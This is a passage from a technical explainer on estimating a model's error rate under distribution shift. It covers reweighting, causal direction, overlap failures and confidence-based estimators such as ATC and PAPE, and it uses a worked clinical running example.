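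The same applies to learned representations, the lists of numbers that a neural network computes from its inputs. Some methods train a network to produce representations with the same distribution in the source and the target. If they succeed, every importance weight on the representation equals 1, and the reweighted estimate equals the source error rate. A network that maps every patient to the same number also matches the distributions, and in the running example it would give an estimate of 8% instead of 14%. The true probability P(Y=1|X) is one representation that is sufficient for the outcome. A model's confidence score is sufficient only if it preserves everything in the inputs that bears on the outcome.

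If label shift holds for a set of inputs, it also holds for any subset or summary of them. For example, if ill patients have the same joint distribution of age and sex in both populations, they also have the same age distribution. An analyst who assumes label shift can therefore work from one simple summary, such as a classifier's yes-or-no output, though the estimate may be noisier. Covariate shift can hold for the full set of inputs but fail for a subset, so an analyst who reweights on a few convenient columns is making a strong assumption that it holds for those columns.

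### Which way does causation run?

The best-known general argument for a stable P(Y|X) comes from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012). It starts from the idea that a mechanism of nature works the same way whatever its inputs. Their example is splicing, in which cells cut and rejoin genetic messages. Genomes differ between species, but the basic splicing mechanism is plausibly much the same, so a good model of how sequences determine splicing might carry over from one species to another. More generally, if X causes Y, then P(X) describes how the causes are distributed and P(Y|X) describes the mechanism. They assume that neither carries information about the other. A change in P(X) is then no reason to expect a change in P(Y|X), and they conclude that P(Y|X) stays the same.

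If the outcome causes the inputs, the argument favours label shift instead. When somebody writes a digit by hand, the intention to write a 7 produces the image. The stable part is P(X|Y), the way people draw a 7. By Bayes' rule,

P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) P(Y) / P(X)

so the right reading of an ambiguous scrawl depends on how common sevens are. Diseases and symptoms work the same way: a cough is stronger evidence of flu during an epidemic.

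Castro and colleagues distinguish the two directions in medical imaging by asking whether the label could have been different if somebody had digitally edited the image. For photographs of skin lesions, the answer depends on where the label came from. Editing the photograph would not have changed a biopsy result, so in that case the disease causes the image. It could have changed a dermatologist's verdict on the photograph, so there the image causes the label. Labels taken from radiology reports are harder to classify because the radiologist may have relied on blood tests as well as the scan.

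The argument doesn't establish that the mechanism stays the same, because the mechanism may change for reasons unrelated to P(X). For example, age can affect illness and illness can't affect age, yet a new drug can change the illness rate at every age. Schölkopf and colleagues treat such changes as a separate scenario, and they say that their paper proves no theorems. Their evidence comes from a related prediction that extra unlabelled inputs should not help a model learn when inputs cause outcomes. They re-analysed published results on numerical prediction and found that unlabelled inputs reduced the error in all seven datasets where they judged that the outcome caused some of the inputs. In nine datasets where they judged that the inputs caused the outcome, there was usually little improvement. These results support the claim that P(X) and P(Y|X) are unrelated within one population when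 inputs cause outcomes, but they don't test whether P(Y|X) stays the same in another population.

#### Records that mix causes and effects

Many medical records contain both causes of a disease, such as age, and effects of it, such as an abnormal heart trace. Blaas and colleagues analyse the case in which age V affects both the disease Y and the trace X, and the disease also affects the trace. For patients of a given age,

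P(Y | X, V) is proportional to P(X | Y, V) P(Y | V)

Neither factor on the right depends on how common each age is, so P(Y|X,V) stays the same if the age mix changes but the two factors don't. If the record leaves out age, P(Y|X) will generally change, because the same trace comes from a different mix of ages. Reweighting on both age and trace therefore works as long as the disease is as common at each age as before. If the disease becomes more common among older people for some unrecorded reason, P(Y|V) changes, and P(Y|X,V) changes with it. This happened with the blood marker, where assuming covariate shift given age and marker produced an estimate of 17.2% instead of the true 20%.

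When the relationship between inputs and outcomes differs between groups, the effect on a model's performance can be large or small. In one simulation, the same trace pointed towards disease in one group of patients and away from it in the other. A model that ignored the group did worse than chance once the second group's share had risen from 40% to over 80%. The same researchers also tested models on a public collection of 21,837 heart recordings, raising the share of patients over 74 from 25% to as much as 90%. Adding age to the model helped only slightly, and not for every diagnosis. They created the shift in age by resampling patients, which left disease rates at each age roughly unchanged. Those rates might change in a real move to another hospital.

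#### Hidden causes of both inputs and outcome

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded variable that affects both the inputs and the outcome, whereas the prior treatment needs only to affect the outcome. Reddy and colleagues point out that one change in a hidden confounder can shift P(X), P(Y), P(X|Y) and P(Y|X) all at once. The joint distribution of X and Y given the confounder stays the same, but an analyst who can't see the confounder can't use that fact. The causal argument fails here even if every input causes the outcome. For example, a state's economic policies may influence both household incomes and who receives food stamps, so families with the same income may have different chances of receiving them in two states.

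Reddy and colleagues found all four kinds of shift in each of eight tabular datasets and inferred that hidden confounding was present. The inference is weak, because a change in eligibility rules combined with a different mix of households would produce the same shifts. The sizes they report for conditional shift can't be right, because the information measure they use cannot exceed 1 for a yes-or-no outcome, and they report values of about 2 for seven of the eight datasets.

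Their accuracy figures don't support the idea that using only inputs that cause the outcome is enough to keep the error rate steady. Averaged over the benchmark datasets, the accuracy of XGBoost, a standard decision-tree method, fell from 81.2% in the source to 69.9% in the target when it used only inputs classed as causes. With all available inputs, it fell less, from 85.2% to 77.0%. Part of each drop may come from a different mix of cases, so the figures don't isolate the conditional shift.

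#### How cases got into the source data

The strongest reason to assume covariate shift is a known selection rule. Suppose a clinic checks the true condition of a random 10% of younger cleared patients and a random 50% of older ones, and wants the error rate for all cleared patients. The checked patients are the source and the whole group is the target. Within each age group, the clinic chose whom to check at random, so the source and target illness rates match by design. Statisticians call outcomes "missing at random" when the chance of observing them depends only on recorded information. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) notes that this condition implies covariate shift between the complete cases and the target population.

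The design fails if selection also depends on the outcome. Suppose 1,000 older patients have been cleared and 100 of them are ill. Doctors check those who still feel unwell, who include 90 of the ill patients and 360 of the 900 healthy ones. Among the 450 checked patients, 20% are ill, twice the true 10%. Reweighting on age applies this 20% to older patients in the target population, so the estimate is too high even though both groups come from the same clinic in the same month.

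Biopsies of skin lesions raise a similar problem, which Castro and colleagues use as an example of selection bias. Doctors biopsy only lesions that look suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels does not represent skin lesions in general. If the doctors judged only by the photograph in the record, P(Y|X) would be right for the kinds of lesion they biopsy, but the source would contain no harmless-looking lesions. If they also asked whether the lesion had grown, selection would depend on something linked to cancer that the record omits, and P(Y|X) would be wrong as well.

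### Has the outcome changed its meaning, or the model changed behaviour?

A conditional shift can occur without any change in the patients. In November 2017, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80, which raised the share of American adults classified as having the condition from about 32% to about 46%. The correct label for someone with a reading of 135/85 changed from "no" to "yes". A model that had learned the old definition would still label such people "no", and reweighting its old errors could not have predicted that it would now be wrong about all of them.

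Castro and colleagues call a change of this kind "annotation shift". It can also come from hospitals that use slightly different grading scales, or from trainees who label images differently than senior radiologists would. They see no clear remedy without knowing how the labelling changed, and say that correcting it may require recalibrating the labels or relabelling some cases. The inputs can change meaning too. A model developed on high-resolution research scans may be used on images from ordinary hospital scanners, where the same faint spot is more likely to be noise. An analyst should therefore compare the written definitions, the equipment and the people who assign labels before comparing distributions.

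Recorded error rates can also depend on how thoroughly a clinic tests. Suppose the source clinic tested every cleared patient, but the target clinic tests only those who return with symptoms, and half of the ill patients in each group never return. If the true rates are 5% and 20% as before, the target clinic will record rates of 2.5% and 10%, and an overall error rate of 7%. The reweighted estimate is 14%, which is the correct share of ill patients among those cleared. An analyst who compared the two figures might wrongly conclude that the estimate had failed.

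Using a model can change the outcomes it predicts. In 2015, the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues described models that had been trained on hospital records to predict deaths from pneumonia and had learned that asthma lowered a patient's risk. Patients with asthma did die less often in those records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did well. The models were meant to help decide which patients to admit. If doctors had sent asthma patients home because their predicted risk was low, those patients would have lost the care that had kept it low, and the same inputs would have led to more deaths. The researchers judged the most accurate model too risky to use on patients. An error rate measured before a model influences anyone's care may not hold in a population where doctors act on its predictions.

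### Questions to answer before reweighting

- Does anything outside the record affect the model's errors, and could it be more or less common in the target among cases with the same inputs?
- Among source cases that the reweighting treats as alike, does the error rate vary with any input left out?
- Does the outcome cause any of the inputs? If so, could it have become more or less common for reasons that the record doesn't show?
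- How did cases get into the source data, and did their chance of getting in depend on the outcome, even after allowing for the inputs?
- Do both populations define and measure the outcome and the inputs in the same way?
- Will anyone act on the model's output in a way that changes the outcome, or changes whose outcome gets checked?

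## Reweighting the known errors and checking that the populations overlap

Morrison and colleagues describe three ways to estimate the target's error rate, assuming that covariate shift holds for some set of inputs. Suppose there are n source cases with known losses ℓᵢ, none used to train the model, and m target cases for which only the inputs are known. Let ŵ(x) be an estimate of the importance weight and R̂(x) an estimate of the source's conditional risk, obtained for instance by regressing the loss on the inputs.

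Importance weighting averages the source losses after multiplying each by its weight:

(1/n) Σ ŵ(xᵢ) ℓᵢ, summed over source cases

The conditional-loss estimator predicts the loss for each target case and averages the predictions:

(1/m) Σ R̂(xⱼ), summed over target cases

The doubly robust estimator starts from the same predictions, then uses the weighted source cases to correct for how far the predictions miss:

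(1/m) Σ R̂(xⱼ) + (1/n) Σ ŵ(xᵢ) [ℓᵢ − R̂(xᵢ)]

Weighting requires correct weights, and the conditional-loss estimator requires correct predicted losses. The doubly robust estimator works if either is correct. The running example shows this for cases where the analyst gets one or both wrong.

| Weights (younger, older) | Predicted error rates (younger, older) | Weighting | Conditional loss | Doubly robust |
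|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 3 (right) | 5%, 20% (right) | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| 0.5, 3 (right) | 8%, 8% | 14% | 8% | 14% |
| 1, 1 | 5%, 20% (right) | 8% | 14% | 14% |
| 1, 1 | 8%, 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| 0.6, 2.6 | 6%, 18% | 12.8% | 13.2% | 13.8% |

In the second row, the predictions are 3 points too high for younger patients and 12 points too low for older ones. The correction is 0.8 × 0.5 × (−3) + 0.2 × 3 × 12 = 6 points, which brings 8% up to 14%. In general, with unlimited data, the doubly robust estimate is off by

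E_P[(ŵ(X) − w(X)) (R_P(X) − R̂(X))]

This is a product of two errors, so it is small when both are small, as in the last row.

The usual confidence interval around a weighting or conditional-loss estimate is valid only if the fitted model's error shrinks about as fast as 1/√n, and the errors of flexible machine-learning methods shrink more slowly than that. With the doubly robust estimator, only the product of the two models' errors has to shrink that fast, so an analyst can use flexible methods for both models.

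Morrison and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets with ten inputs, in which squared terms affected both the outcome and the chance of being in the source. The unadjusted error estimate from the source was 12% too low. One adjusted estimator relied on a model of the outcome, another on a model of the chance of being in the source, and a doubly robust estimator used both. Leaving the squared terms out of one model biased the estimator that relied on it alone, but not the doubly robust one. Leaving them out of both models biased all three. A doubly robust estimate based on flexible curves was off by 1.1%.

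They also applied the estimators to a model that predicts lung cancer within six years. The source was a screening trial with 25,825 participants, half of whom they kept for testing. The target was all US adults eligible for screening, represented by 189 people in a national health survey that doesn't record later cancers. They measured error with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. Weighting gave a score of 0.052 (standard error 0.0075), the conditional-loss estimator 0.049 (0.0049), and the doubly robust estimator 0.049 (0.0067). All three were well above the unadjusted score. The conditional-loss estimator had the smallest standard error, but that figure doesn't account for the possibility that the regression has the wrong form.

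Theory doesn't settle whether weighting or regression is better. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* cites a 2012 result by Yu and Szepesvári that regression generally converges more slowly than kernel mean matching, which weights the source inputs to resemble the target's. Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, reply that when the loss is in the function class the theory assumes, plain regression needs about as many samples.

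### Getting the weights from a classifier

With two age groups, the analyst can count. With many inputs, estimating p(x) and q(x) separately is difficult, so the usual method is to pool the two samples and train a classifier to tell target cases from source cases. At input x, the pool should contain source and target cases in the proportion n p(x) to m q(x). If g(x) is the classifier's probability that a case with input x comes from the target, then

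g(x) / (1 − g(x)) = m q(x) / (n p(x)), and so w(x) = (n/m) × g(x) / (1 − g(x))

*Optimal Aggregation of Prediction Intervals under Unsupervised Domain Shift* (2024) derives the weights by multiplying the odds that a patient comes from the target by n/m, where n is the number of source patients and m the number of target patients. This factor corrects for unequal sample sizes. Suppose there are 1,000 source patients, 800 younger and 200 older, and 500 target patients, 200 younger and 300 older. The odds of coming from the target are 200/800 = 0.25 for a younger patient and 300/200 = 1.5 for an older one. Multiplying by 1,000/500 gives weights of 0.5 and 3. An analyst who forgot the factor would report an error of 7% instead of 14%.

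Tasche notes that duplicating or discarding cases to balance the classifier's training data leaves the weights unchanged, as long as the factor uses the class shares in the balanced data. If the analyst copies each target patient once, the odds become 0.5 and 3 and the factor becomes 1. Keeping the old factor of 2 would give 28%. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n avoids both mistakes, because any constant cancels. Steingrimsson and colleagues show that the odds are proportional to the density ratio even when nobody knows what fraction of each population was sampled.

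The classifier has to give accurate probabilities, which is harder than sorting cases correctly. A probability of 95% means odds of 19, and a probability of 99% means odds of 99, so an error of four points changes the weight about fivefold. Adil and Błasiok prove that logistic regression yields good enough weights when both populations belong to the same exponential family, a group of distributions that includes the bell curve. But their guarantee requires a number of samples that grows with the eighth power of the desired accuracy, so halving the permitted error multiplies it by 256. The theorem therefore doesn't help in choosing a sample size, though logistic regression may need far fewer samples in practice.

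The model's error on the target population can also be estimated without weights. In *Nearest Neighbor Sampling for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, Portier, Truquet and Yamane (2024) give each target case the outcome of the most similar source case, then score the model's output against it. They show that one neighbour works better than several, so there is nothing to tune. Part of the estimate's error comes from the distance to the neighbour and shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of source cases and d is the number of inputs. With ten inputs, halving that part requires about 1,000 times as many source cases.

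### Effective sample size

Weighting makes the estimate depend heavily on a few source cases. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

For 1,000 source patients, the weights sum to 800 × 0.5 + 200 × 3 = 1,000, and their squares sum to 800 × 0.25 + 200 × 9 = 2,000. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000²/2,000 = 500, so the 1,000 source labels provide as much information as 500 equally weighted labels.

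The formula treats errors as equally variable in every group, but here the older group has both the larger weight and the more variable errors. If the target's age mix is known, the standard error of the 14% estimate is about 1.7 points, the same as from 405 labelled target patients. Reweighting on more inputs usually lowers the effective sample size further. It is 345 in the earlier example, where reweighting on treatment as well as age gave weights of 0.5, 1.5 and 6 and raised the estimate from 14% to 20%.

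Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, note that a few large weights can greatly inflate the variance, so they choose how strongly to weight. They are fitting a model for the target, but an analyst can make the same compromise when estimating error. The analyst can shrink all the weights, for example by taking square roots, or clip them by replacing any weight above a limit with the limit. The estimates below divide by the sum of the weights.

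| Weights | Younger | Older | Estimate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 8% | 1,000 |
| Square roots | 0.71 | 1.73 | 10.7% | 832 |
| Clipped at 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 12.5% | 640 |
| Full | 0.5 | 3 | 14% | 500 |

Clipping the weights at 2 estimates the error rate of a population in which half the patients are older, a mix between the source and the target. Whether clipping helps depends on the sample size. With 1,000 source patients, it raises the typical error of the estimate from 1.7 to 2.1 points, because the bias of 1.5 points outweighs the gain in precision. With 100 patients, it lowers the typical error from 5.5 to 4.9 points. An analyst who clips should report the estimate at several limits, because an estimate that keeps changing as the limit rises depends on the cases with the largest weights.

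Adil and Błasiok drop source cases whose weights exceed the limit. Their guarantee requires that only a small share of target cases have weights that large, because the dropped cases add nothing to the estimate. In the running example, a limit of 2 would drop every older patient and leave an estimate of 0.4 × 5% = 2%.

### When the source lacks a group

Now suppose the source clinic cleared only younger patients, while 60% of the target population is older. The importance weight for an older patient is 0.6/0, and the conditional risk R_P(older) is an average over no patients, so both are undefined. More data from the same clinic wouldn't change that. Without further assumptions, the older group's error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, and the target's overall rate anything from 2% to 62%.

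A group can be missing from the source data by rule or by chance. A trial that excludes people over 65 will never contain any. A group that makes up 0.1% of the source population has a 37% chance of being missing from a sample of 1,000, but a larger sample would probably include it. With many inputs, chance gaps are unavoidable. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have more than a million combinations, so most of the combinations in the target will have no exact match in the source, and the analyst must rely on similar cases. Adding inputs can therefore make the assumption of covariate shift more believable while making overlap worse.

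Even full overlap doesn't guarantee a usable estimate. For example, a single input might follow a bell curve in the source, and one with the same centre but 1.5 times as wide in the target. Every value can then occur in both populations, but the weights have no upper limit and the average squared weight is infinite. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) develops methods for estimating such weights, but better estimates don't add source cases in the tails.

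### Trimming, dropping the input, or extrapolating

Clipping can't repair a missing group, because the group has no source cases and so no weights to clip. *Transportability without positivity* (Zivich, Edwards and colleagues, 2023) compares three other responses, using a treatment effect instead of an error rate. In its example, a clinic wants to know whether more patients get tested for sexually transmitted infections if a text message offers them a home kit rather than a walk-in test. The trial data cover only men, but 57% of the clinic's patients are women. The researchers had removed the women from a real trial, so they could compare each answer with the one from the full data.

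One response is to trim the target population to men. In the running example, the analyst would report an error rate of 5% for younger patients and nothing for older ones. This correctly answers a narrower question, and is useful if the clinic stops using the model on older patients. If the clinic uses the model on everyone, it still has no error estimate for 60% of its patients. Zivich and colleagues make the same point about the women at their clinic, for whom somebody must choose a type of message whether or not the analysis covers them.

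The analyst can also drop the input that causes the problem and adjust for the rest. Age is the only input in the running example, so without it the estimate for everyone is 5%. This assumes that older patients have the same error rate as younger ones, but the analyst included age because the rates were likely to differ.

The remaining response is to extrapolate. A regression does this automatically, but the source data can't show which regression to trust. Suppose the source error rate is 4% for patients in their forties, 6% in their fifties and 9% in their sixties. A straight line fits these rates to within a third of a percentage point and predicts 14% for patients in their eighties. Growth of 50% per decade fits them exactly and predicts 20%.

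Zivich and colleagues prefer to extrapolate openly, fitting a statistical model where there are data and adding a second model, based on outside knowledge, where there are none. The second model's parameters have a range of plausible values, so the answer is also a range. If earlier studies suggested that models like the one being evaluated err two to five times as often on older patients, the error rate for those patients would be 10% to 25% and the overall rate 8% to 17%. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) applies the idea to inputs such as exact age, where only part of the range lacks overlap.

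The objection that this relies on guesswork applies equally to the alternatives. Trimming and then using the result for everyone, or dropping the input, amounts to adding an outside model in which the missing group is certain to be no different. In the clinic example, neither restriction answered the original question accurately, but the combined model did when its outside information was good. The test was generous, however, because the "accurate outside information" was estimated from the full trial, including the women who had been removed.

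### Defining conditional shift without overlap

Most measures of conditional shift compare outcomes at the same input in the two populations, so they are undefined at inputs that one population lacks. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2025) and *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) instead compare each target input with nearby source inputs. They use optimal transport, which pairs inputs from the two populations so that the average distance between paired inputs is as small as possible. A small penalty on concentrated pairings ensures exactly one best pairing, γ*. The conditional shift is the average distance between the outcome distributions of paired inputs. The 2025 paper calls this "total pair Y|X shift" and the 2026 paper calls it "γ*-Y|X shift".

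Both papers prove the same bound:

target error ≤ source error + L_h L′_ℓ S_cov + L_ℓ S_cpt

S_cov is the distance under the best pairing, including the penalty, and S_cpt is the conditional shift just defined. L_h limits how fast the model's output can change with the input. L_ℓ and L′_ℓ limit how fast the loss can change with the outcome and with the model's output, respectively.

To calculate the bound for the source with no older patients, let the distance between the two age groups be 1. Because every source patient is younger, 40% of the pairs join two younger patients and 60% join a younger patient to an older one, so S_cov is 0.6. If 20% of older target patients are ill, the illness rates in the mixed pairs differ by 15 points, and S_cpt is 0.6 × 15 = 9 points. The model clears everyone, so its output never changes and L_h is 0. With a right-or-wrong loss, L_ℓ is 1. The bound is 5%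 + 0 + 9% = 14%, which equals the true error rate.

The covariate shift assumption may still hold despite those 9 points. Older patients may be ill at the same 20% rate everywhere, and the source clinic never saw them. The method counts this ordinary effect of age as conditional shift because it compares different inputs. So an analyst can't tell from a large S_cpt whether reweighting would have worked with a broader source sample.

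The method also needs outcomes from both populations. An analyst who has a random sample of target outcomes can simply average the model's errors on them, so the bound is more useful for explaining a drop in performance than for predicting one. The estimated bound can also be too high, because the estimator compares individual outcomes rather than illness rates. Two younger patients will sometimes have different outcomes even though their group's rate is the same. In this example, as the samples grow, the estimated shift would approach 17.6 points instead of 9, and the bound would approach 22.6%. Chen and Xia prove a limit on this excess, which vanishes when inputs fully determine outcomes.

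Chen and Xia (2026) tested the bound on data about the heat stability of enzymes, from a contest in which thousands of entrants had struggled to predict results for new enzyme families. They trained a model on 60 families, and the estimated bound closely followed its errors on the other 120. On photographs and drawings of the same kinds of object, the bound was much looser but still rose and fell with the error. Chen and Xia attribute the contest's difficulty to a large conditional shift between families. Their measure mixes conditional shift with gaps in the inputs, so some of that shift may reflect differences between the families' inputs.

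### Which failures the data reveal

Extreme weights and a small effective sample size are the most familiar signs of poor overlap. Another is a population classifier that is almost always right, because this means few inputs are common in both samples. In the original running example, with equal numbers of source and target cases, the best classifier is right 70% of the time.

Near-perfect classification also makes the weights unreliable. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann, 2020) shows that when two populations are far apart, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly and still give a poor density ratio. In its one-parameter example, the estimate was still far from the truth with 10,000 samples, and each further improvement of the same size required multiplying the sample size. *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) explains how this happens with logistic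 regression. If a boundary separates the two samples completely, the fit keeps improving as the coefficients grow, so the estimated ratios move towards zero or infinity.

Rhodes and colleagues get better ratios by building a chain of intermediate datasets and multiplying the ratios between neighbouring ones. For error estimation, this solves only half of the problem, because even exact weights can leave too few effective cases. The 2021 paper's example has two round bell curves in two dimensions, centred at (0, 0) and (3, 3). With exact weights, it would take about 66 million cases from one to provide a single effective case from the other.

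A classifier can separate the two populations almost perfectly even when they overlap in the features that matter for the error estimate. For example, if the two hospitals' scans have different text in the corner, the classifier can tell them apart by the text alone. If the text affects neither the outcome nor the model's output, the analyst can remove it and retrain the classifier.

The usual warning signs can also be absent. When the source has no older patients, each younger patient has a weight of 0.4/1 = 0.4. No weight is extreme, the effective sample size is the full 1,000, and the best population classifier is right only 80% of the time. All three results are misleadingly reassuring because the patients with infinite weight aren't in the source sample. The problem does show in the average weight, which should be close to 1 but is 0.4, the share of the target that the source covers.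 Dividing by the sum of the weights hides this, so the analyst should check the average first. It also helps to list the target cases that the classifier is nearly certain about, or those that are far from any source case.

Comparing the weighted source inputs with the target's can also reveal some errors in the model of the weights. The two should have similar distributions, as they do in the running example, where 0.2 × 3 = 60% of the weighted source is older. The comparison should cover the spread and combinations of inputs as well as their averages. A classifier too simple to detect a difference between the populations will still produce moderate weights and a large effective sample size, so the comparison should also include features that the classifier did not use.

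*Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models* (Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh, 2023) extends these estimators to allow a chosen amount of conditional shift. It notes that overlap is testable in principle, though difficult to test with many inputs. None of these checks can reveal a conditional shift, because the weights, the effective sample size and all three estimates do not depend on the target's outcomes.

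## Estimates built on the model's own confidence or on agreement between models

Importance weights are rarely practical for neural networks that read images or text, because the inputs of the two populations are often too easy to tell apart. Most methods for such models therefore use the model's outputs on the unlabelled target cases. They measure how confident the model is in each answer, or how often a second model gives a different one. Since unlabelled data alone can't identify the error rate, each method has to assume something about how these outputs relate to errors in the target population, and assuming covariate shift usually isn't enough.

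### Average confidence

A neural network classifier normally assigns a probability to every possible label and predicts the most probable one. That highest probability is its confidence. The simplest estimator, average confidence, uses the mean confidence over the target cases as the estimated accuracy. If the mean confidence is 90%, the estimated error rate is 10%.

The estimate is right if the model is calibrated in the target, meaning that it is right in 90% of the target cases where it is 90% confident, and likewise for every other confidence level. Calibration in the source doesn't guarantee this, even under covariate shift. In the running example, a model that is 92% confident about every patient it clears is calibrated in the source, where 8% of cleared patients are ill. But its average confidence also gives an estimated error rate of 8% in the target, where the true rate is 14%. If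 the model is instead 95% confident about younger patients and 80% confident about older ones, its average confidence in the target is 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 80% = 86%, which gives the correct 14%. This works because the model's confidence reflects everything about age that helps predict errors.

Neural networks also tend to be overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects for this by dividing the network's raw scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, choose T so that average confidence on labelled source cases equals the accuracy there. Another correction, difference of confidences (DoC), starts from the source accuracy and adds the change in average confidence:

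estimated target accuracy = source accuracy + (average target confidence − average source confidence)

DoC assumes that the model is overconfident by the same amount in both populations. The best correction varies. *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* (Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues, 2025) found that average confidence beat more complex estimators in many simulated covariate shifts with yes-or-no outcomes, but the ranking depended heavily on the case.

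### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which has three steps:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled source cases that it was not trained on.
2. Choose a threshold t so that the share of source cases with confidence below t equals this error rate.
3. Count the share of target cases with confidence below t. This is the estimated error rate in the target.

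Here is an example with ten cases from each population.

| | Confidence |
|---|---|
| Source | 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.93, 0.90 (wrong), 0.86, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.59 (wrong) |
| Target | 0.98, 0.94, 0.91, 0.85, 0.78, 0.72, 0.69, 0.63, 0.57, 0.53 |

The model is wrong about two of the ten source cases, so ATC needs a threshold that two of them fall below, and t = 0.70 works. Four target cases fall below 0.70, so ATC estimates an error rate of 40%. The average confidence is 84% in the source and 76% in the target, so uncorrected average confidence gives an error rate of 24%. DoC subtracts the 8-point drop in confidence from the source accuracy of 80%, which gives an accuracy of 72%, or an error rate of 28%. The analyst can't tell from the unlabelled target cases which of the three estimates is closest to the true error rate.

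The threshold doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. One source error lies above it, at 0.90, and one correct answer lies below it, at 0.66. In general,

error rate − share below t = share wrong and above t − share correct and below t

ATC is therefore exact when errors with confidence above t are as common as correct answers with confidence below t. The choice of t makes them equally common in the source, but covariate shift can change that. For example, if the target contained only cases like the first five in the source, ATC would estimate an error rate of 0%, although the model was wrong about one of those five.

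Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in one simple setting. One feature always determines the outcome, and a second, spurious feature usually agrees with it. In the target, the two features disagree at a different rate. If the model relies on both features, all its errors and all the cases below the threshold are ones where the features disagree. The error rate and the share of cases below the threshold then change in proportion, so the same threshold remains correct. But if the first feature also takes a narrower range of values in the target, ATC can overestimate the accuracy. This is also a covariate shift, because the first feature still determines the outcome.

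### Tests on images and text

In 2022, Garg and colleagues claimed that ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. The table shows some of their results as the average gap, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy. All methods used temperature scaling, and this version of ATC measured confidence by the entropy of the predicted probabilities. "Disagreement" is how often two separately trained models give different answers.

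| Data | Average confidence | DoC | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, newly collected | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, artificially corrupted | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| RxRx1 microscope images | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Living-17, new kinds of animal | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds of object | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

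ATC has the smallest error in every row. The next best method's error is about 7 times as large on ImageNet, but only 1.1 times as large on RxRx1. In the last two rows, the target contains subtypes absent from the training data, such as a new breed within a known class, and even the best estimate was off by more than 11 points.

Later comparisons found a smaller advantage for ATC. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues tested three image classification tasks under 197 shifts. Most of the shifts were artificial corruptions, and seven used skin-lesion photographs from other institutions. ATC's accuracy estimates were off by 4.4 points on average, compared with 7.3 for temperature-scaled confidence and 10.4 for DoC. Some classes had few training examples, and setting a separate threshold for each predicted class reduced ATC's error to 3.5 points. Estimates of other measures were much worse. For the F1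 score, which combines false positives and missed positives, the standard methods were off by 21 points on average and their class-by-class versions by 14.

Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues designed their tool for changes in how images are made, such as a new scanner. They advise users to make sure that the labelling rules are the same and that patients come from similar regions and demographic groups. Their advice excludes the change in age mix in the running example, even though that change is an ordinary covariate shift.

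Confidence can also mislead when the right answers haven't changed. Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, asked models that take both images and text whether a given object was in a photograph. Some photographs had text pasted over them saying that a visible object was absent. Models that gave the wrong answer because of the text often stayed confident. Choosing a model by its confidence led to an error rate more than 40 percentage points above that of the best model. *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (2023) proposes flagging cases that lie too far from the training data, where confidence is least trustworthy.

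Some newer methods compare the model's predictions with source labels or with a second model's predictions. Confidence optimal transport (COT) measures how far the model's predicted probabilities in the target are from the labels in the source, which makes sense only if each label is about as common in both. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds a second model, CLIP, trained on a broad collection of images and captions. The method rescales CLIP's probabilities to match the first model's confidence, averages the two sets of predictions, and checks how well the first model agrees with the result. Its estimates were off by 6.5 points on average, compared with 6.7 for a version of COT with a threshold. With SigLIP in place of CLIP, they were off by 7.3 points, so the choice of second model made more difference than the 0.2-point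 improvement over COT.

### PAPE: recalibrating confidence with importance weights

Average confidence fails under covariate shift when cases with the same confidence have different error rates and their mix changes. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, correct for this with a method called Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE). It is designed for yes-or-no outcomes:

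1. Estimate importance weights with a classifier, as in ordinary reweighting.
2. Using the source cases and their weights, fit a curve that converts the model's score into the probability of a positive outcome.
3. Apply the curve to the score of each target case to get a probability c.
4. Fill in an expected confusion matrix, a table that counts correct and incorrect predictions of each kind. If the model predicts "yes", add c to the true positives and 1 − c to the false positives. If it predicts "no", add c to the false negatives and 1 − c to the true negatives.

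The analyst can then calculate accuracy, F1 or any other measure based on these four counts. For the model that gives every cleared patient an 8% chance of illness, weights of 0.5 for younger patients and 3 for older ones produce a curve that converts 8% into 14%. The expected matrix for 1,000 target patients then contains 140 false negatives and 860 true negatives. PAPE therefore gives the correct error rate of 14%, while the model's average confidence gave 8%.

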